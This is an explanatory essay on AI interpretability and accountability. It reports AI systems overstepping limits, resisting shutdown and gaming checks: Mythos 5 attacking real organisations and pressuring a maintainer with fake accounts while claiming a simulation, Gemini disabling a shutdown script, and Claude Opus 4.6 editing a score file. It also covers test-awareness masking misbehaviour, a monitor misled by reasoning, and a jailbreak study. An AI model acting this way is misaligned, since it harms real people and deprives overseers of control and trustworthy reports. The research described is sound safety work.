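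- A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary English, whereas someone has to label the features of a sparse autoencoder.
- The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of texts. If the activation closely resembles the average for "perhaps", for example, the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something confident.

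Both tools describe what an activation seems to contain at one point in the text, but they don't trace the circuit that shows which earlier components produced that content or whether later ones used it. An attribution graph would at least propose such connections. The researchers also read the activations without altering them, so a signal for "this is real" could have been present without affecting what the model did.

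The template lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that described the surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The sentences themselves contained no such words. The difference is in the direction expected from hidden doubt, but it is small.

The NLA results seem more striking. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that the surroundings were real. For instance, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. But "real" could also mean that the page was working properly. Anthropic gives no comparable rate for other parts of the transcript, so it is hard to tell how unusual 19% is.

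The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless. They looked for descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing", and counted an answer only if these descriptions appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five attempts. Of the 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) qualified. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the NLA may have just been describing the text.

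For the research model, 10 of 210 such answers qualified, and there was no reliable signal in answers where it stopped after accepting that the targets were real. Those answers are a useful control only if there were enough of them, and Anthropic does not report the number. If there were only 15, a tool that produced the signal at random in 5% of cases would find none about half the time.

NLAs can also confabulate, fluently describing things the activation does not contain, and the template lens only scores single words. Anthropic therefore concluded that the internal evidence "weakly suggested" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, and called it inconclusive on its own. This caution seems right. The NLA's sentences would be particularly risky evidence in court, because they read like a confession even though a second model wrote them.

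The researchers trusted the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. This is a little surprising, since relying on written reasoning had misled the company in July. It can also mislead software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it could not read the reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless.

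### A second incident in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in a test in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

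At first, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted in August. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They edited the summary from which the model continued its work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

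After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 replays with 16 additions, and in 3 of 25 when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". In Anthropic's replays, by contrast, one blunt line had always ended the original plan. Placement may explain part of the difference, because that line came immediately before the model's next step, while the additions were spread through a long summary.

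Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 kinds that were clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such files, so its presence is not evidence either way. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas careless errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models used such arguments less often, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

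Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, but it also suspected far more often that someone was testing its alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was real.

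Their investigation supports Anthropic's September reading with a different incident and different edits. But it relies on the same kinds of evidence (written reasoning, answers to questions and replays), so it does not confirm what the NLA and the template lens seemed to find. The replays were also simulated, so a model that called them a simulation was right.

The two incidents are enough to reject the July claim that the model acted on an arguably reasonable mistake, but they do not show that it lied. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading, and the contradictions could also arise if the model tends to write whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task. If so, "this is a simulation" was more a result of the model's course of action than the reason for it, and there may be no clear answer to whether the model believed it.

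### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic then searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The rewards the model received for completing tasks during reinforcement learning did not seem to encourage such reasoning overall, since mild forms of it appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in that stage and 2.0% late in it.

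In some faulty computer tasks, the model had excused risky actions, such as paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that the website was simulated, which it was. Because many training environments are simulations, the researchers suspect that models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version trained without them, which its employees found much more usable. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of these exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed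 to the model's behaviour.

For the security company whose database the model entered, this may be more useful than any description of activations, because it identifies a decision that someone can answer for. But it explains a tendency rather than this particular run. The scope reminder comes closer to explaining the run, since it shows what would have stopped the model at a given moment, but it doesn't show the computation that made the model continue.

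Other researchers can check only part of this investigation. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the reasoning and judge the evidence. Repeating the replays requires a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because those safeguards would block the task almost immediately. Repeating the internal readings requires access to the model's activations.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR had not published its findings on either incident by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, without the access METR has for the incident investigation.

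## Attempts to scale circuit analysis to whole models

Anthropic's investigators explained what they could of the Mythos 5 run without tracing a circuit. Researchers have traced circuits only in far smaller networks or on far shorter prompts. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) made the first serious attempt on a large language model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

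### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The researchers studied a narrow part of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, where it must reply with the letter of one of four options labelled A to D. They asked how the model gets from the right option's text to its letter, not how it knows which option is right.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers measured how much each one directly raised or lowered the logits of the four answer letters, then used activation patching to check which ones mattered, and found that only a small set did. Some of the heads in this set, which the researchers called "correct letter" heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and copied it, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small copy "Mary".

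They then tried to find out how such a head recognises the correct label. In Chinchilla, each of a head's query and key vectors has 128 numbers, but on ordinary questions the researchers could compress them to a few dimensions without making the head perform worse. Those dimensions seemed to represent a place in a list. If the third option was right, the query would encode "third item" and match the key at the label C.

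Under this explanation, the heads match only places in a list, so they should work equally well with any labels. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, the explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The heads must also have been using something else, which the study did not identify.

Attribution and patching worked on Chinchilla much as they had on GPT-2, despite Chinchilla's larger size. Interpreting the parts they located was harder. An expert who had tested only questions labelled A to D would have given a court a tidy explanation that failed on questions with different labels. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues got further with similar heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they too could trace only part of how the model recognised the right answer.

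### Handing the labelling to machines

Most of the manual work in circuit analysis is in this second stage, grouping the parts and naming them. *ADAG* automates this stage for attribution graphs made of a model's own neurons.

It computes two lists of numbers for each neuron in the graph. One list records how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation a, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each possible output:

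contribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

contribution to logit j = a · ∂zⱼ/∂a

People usually label a neuron by looking at the token where it is most active, which can be misleading because the activation may depend on earlier text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended on text further back.

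The software then groups neurons that have similar causes and similar effects. If p is the similarity of two neurons' causes and q the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is 2pq/(p + q). For example, if two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and p is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, then q is 0 and so is their overall similarity. With an ordinary average, their similarity would be 0.45, and they might end up in one group, where they would partly cancel out. With 64 groups, a standard clustering method put neurons with completely opposite effects together in 10.3% of pairs, compared with 0.0% for the new method.

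Finally, one language model writes several descriptions of each group. Another predicts the group's numbers from each description, and the software keeps the description that gives the best predictions. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the average correlation between predicted and real causes was 0.774, almost the same as the 0.779 for labels written by people. For effects, the automatic descriptions did better, at 0.812 against 0.648. This comparison favours the software somewhat, because it selected its descriptions by the same score. For the causes of the important "say Austin" group, the automatic description did poorly, scoring 0.437 against 0.665 for the human label. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

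The researchers also used the method on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The jailbreak got Llama to give harmful medical advice, and the software found groups of neurons that were responsible and could be steered. This is closer to what an investigator would need than a study of state capitals.

Even good descriptions of groups still need to be tested as explanations of a circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had an AI agent do the testing as well. Their agent, HYVE, examines a circuit's components one at a time. It observes a component's activations, proposes what the component does, and writes and runs code for an experiment that could refute the proposal. If the experiment refutes it, the agent tries again.

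To grade the agent, the researchers needed circuits whose functions were already known. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had built by compiling short programs, such as counting or sorting, into weights and then retraining them to look more natural. The programs show what each of the 163 components is for. The researchers left out the names task because an agent might remember the published circuit. A court should worry about this too, because an agent that has read the literature could produce a convincing account of a famous mechanism without finding it in the model under examination.

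| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component's general role correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component's description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuit's overall task correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores in the top row are less impressive than they look, because there were only five possible roles and 72 of the 163 components had the same one. An agent that always chose that role would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better guide to whether the agent understood a component, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. The circuits were also small, with about two components on average, and the agent did not have to find them.

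Khan and colleagues report that the stronger models usually based their first guesses on what they had observed, and more often went wrong later, through incomplete experiment plans, code that failed or hypotheses they never settled. Newer models write much better code, which should reduce some of these failures. The agent did surprisingly well on a natural circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it explained 8 of 10 components correctly, and with GPT-5.4 it got 6 right and 3 partly right.

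Agents make it practical to examine more circuits and repeat each analysis many times. But they do not settle which settings an analyst should use, so two agents could disagree for the same reasons the analysts in Mahale's study did.

### Models built to be readable

Developers could instead train a model so that its circuits are easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which an analyst can follow.

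The models learned to write Python code. In one task, a model had to end a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the output of the first neuron to find the opening mark.
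3. The head copies the output of the second neuron to the end of the text, which raises the logit of the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It still does the task when the rest of the model is ablated, and the model fails without it. This account is far more complete than any for the names task in GPT-2 small, where the MLPs remain unexplained.

Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers correctly predicted that a long text would dilute the average and cause mistakes. An investigator could use similar predictions to tell a lender which applications its system is likely to get wrong.

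Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Larger sparse models did offer a better combination of ability and small circuits, so the trade-off may improve. The researchers have also begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

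A less demanding approach makes only part of the model readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues were among those who worked on inherently interpretable language models in 2026, and the startup Guide Labs released one with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. It passes its internal state through a layer of concepts before computing its logits. Developers label some of the concepts in advance, and the model learns others during training. Each concept adds a known amount to each logit. In an invented example, "unpaid debts" might add 1.5 to the logit of "refuse", "stable job" might subtract 0.7, and a part of the internal state that no concept covers might add 0.4.

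For the refused applicant, this would be much more convenient than an attribution graph. The numbers are exact, and every analyst who opens the model gets the same ones. But the concept layer does not show how the earlier layers activated "unpaid debts", and the applicant's postcode might have triggered it. If the margin for refusal was less than 0.4, the unlabelled part could have determined the outcome.

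### What sparse autoencoders could not do

On 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla study announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, in large part because of sparse autoencoders.

The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, hoping for a readable description of any activation. It measured success by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of features, but came to doubt what this measure meant. An autoencoder with no error would be very useful, but it is much less clear how a small reduction in error helps.

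The remaining error was also larger than it seemed. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often overlooked this because they reported the increase in loss on an ordinary scale. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly later, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than going from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed in a reply but noted that loss is hard to convert precisely into computing power.

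Practical tests were more informative. Google DeepMind expected a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar text than one trained directly on activations. In tests such as detecting harmful requests, it mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for making a model forget something. But the autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows a person's name. Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by collecting examples of it.

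In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers also needed only a rough understanding of the model to show that a test result was misleading. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

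### Google DeepMind's new approach

DeepMind also gave more general reasons. Current models work through long chains of reasoning, call tools and act over many turns, which is much harder to trace than one predicted token. When a component is ablated, others often take over its function, as the backup heads did in GPT-2, so interventions are hard to interpret. The team saw some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that these models would become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

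The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, picks a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. One such task is to uncover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team still works with model internals, including steering, and with classifiers that monitor activations. It also supports sparse autoencoder research aimed at tasks like finding a hidden goal. It doesn't want everyone to stop attempting complete reverse engineering, which it calls "one bet among several".

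Its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows what it means by simple methods. While solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's chain of thought and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

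Such an explanation might satisfy an affected person, since it predicts what would have changed the result. But it depends on the written reasoning being a useful guide, and that assumption failed in Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 incident.

### Anthropic and the Jacobian lens

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. For years its main aim had been to break models down completely into interpretable components and describe how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

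Lindsey's reasons differ from DeepMind's in putting more weight on new needs than on the failure of old methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who only read its text may miss more. Misbehaviour in real systems has also created demand for investigations, which often depend on knowing what a model represented when it acted. The team therefore works on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models reason and how training generalises.

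Its most important new tool is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026. The lens translates an activation in the middle of a model into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ, researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream h at position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and a thousand texts:

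J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ is a single matrix that replaces all the later layers. W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last vector into logits, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The reading consists of the words with the highest scores.

The average is meant to separate a representation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. If a direction raises the score of "debt" by 1 in nearly every text, the lens will detect it. If another direction raises the score by 3 in some texts and lowers it by 3 in equally many, its average effect is zero and the lens will miss it, even if it determined the model's decision about one applicant.

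Researchers tested whether these readings play a causal role. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the model, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four questions, and the model gave the right capital, language, continent and currency for China. The model had used the same intermediate representation to answer all four questions, which would be hard to see from a separate attribution graph for each prompt.

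The lens also revealed signs of misconduct. During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of improving the system. While it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". This may suggest an intention to deceive, but the word could just as easily describe what the model was doing.

The lens covers only single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. An improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 drops groups of activations that give poor readings, and finds intermediate steps more reliably. But the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it classified sentiment and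 answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A model that sorts loan applications into two groups might therefore do so without producing any patterns the lens can read.

Natural language autoencoders, which the investigators used on Mythos 5, have a different weakness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so a description may help the second copy without being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. Both tools are quicker to use than an attribution graph because they leave out most of the steps a graph is meant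 to show.

### Can a large model have a short explanation?

The case for persisting with interpretability is partly about accountability. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that people cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in systems they do not understand. He also said that opacity prevents AI from being used where the law requires an explanation, as in mortgage decisions. He compared the aim to a brain scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, and worried that very powerful AI would arrive before such a tool was ready. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. The team's change of course in 2026 is compatible with that goal, because detecting a problem does not require a complete account of the model.

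Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a complete account of a large model may not exist in a form people could use. Such a model takes up vast storage, while an explanation has to be short enough to understand. If a few pages could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They compare models to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour does not follow from a short list of parts. They also cite the field's record, including the Chinchilla study, and recommend starting with high-level representations that researchers can read and control without tracing every neuron.

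Inspecting Chinchilla's weights at a rate of one per second would take more than 2,000 years. Nanda and colleagues did reduce a network that performs modular addition to one formula, but modular addition is itself a short rule. A language model also stores many facts, such as the capital of Texas, that can't be derived from a formula.

A long explanation can still be usable if people can look up the part they need, as they do with a country's laws when preparing for a trial. An explanation of a model can be indexed this way only to the extent that the model's parts keep the same meaning from one case to the next. Cammarata's work on neurons makes this more plausible, since he believes most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. However, the attention heads studied in Chinchilla show that a description may hold only for the cases an analyst has tried.

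Nanda has become much more pessimistic about the original project. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarised him as thinking that its most ambitious version "is probably dead". Nanda and his team still disagree that model internals have little to offer, and point to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where a very partial understanding was useful.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge all research by its immediate use. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one person argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A third, who had long doubted mechanistic interpretability and linked to the article by Hendrycks and Hiscott, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". *The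 Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that simple methods will often win when methods are judged on practical results, so work that mainly produces understanding may disappear even when it succeeds.

That last objection matters for accountability. A classifier can be excellent at detecting harmful requests without anyone knowing why it works, and a company may reasonably prefer it, but a refused applicant needs to know the reason for the decision. If researchers choose projects only by how well they detect or prevent bad behaviour, methods for explaining ordinary decisions could remain undeveloped.

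### Three goals that people confuse

Much of this argument mixes three goals. One is to explain a whole model, which means knowing its mechanisms well enough to say what it will do on any input. A regulator who wanted proof that a model never uses race, for example, would need something close to this. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is strongest against this goal, and both companies' teams have stopped making it their main aim.

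The GDPR requires a credit scorer to explain any decision on demand. The scorer doesn't have to account for the model's other abilities, but the method has to work on whichever case someone brings, at a reasonable cost. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants a day and an attribution graph takes three hours to interpret, the lender would need 375 analysts working eight-hour days. Even then, at the success rate of Lindsey and colleagues, most applicants would still have no explanation. Automatic descriptions could remove most of the labour, but they can't recover the computation that an error node leaves unexplained. Models with a concept layer look more promising, provided that the unlabelled part is too small to change the result.

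Explaining a few important decisions with a lot of work is more realistic. Investigators can spend weeks on one incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, combine several methods and repeat the most important experiments. They can leave nearly all of the model unexplained if they can show that the unexplained part made no difference in that case. But one success is weak evidence that the same effort would work on the next incident, and someone has to decide which cases deserve it. A harmful attack on a real company clearly does, but this is less clear for CK's refusal, which concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month.
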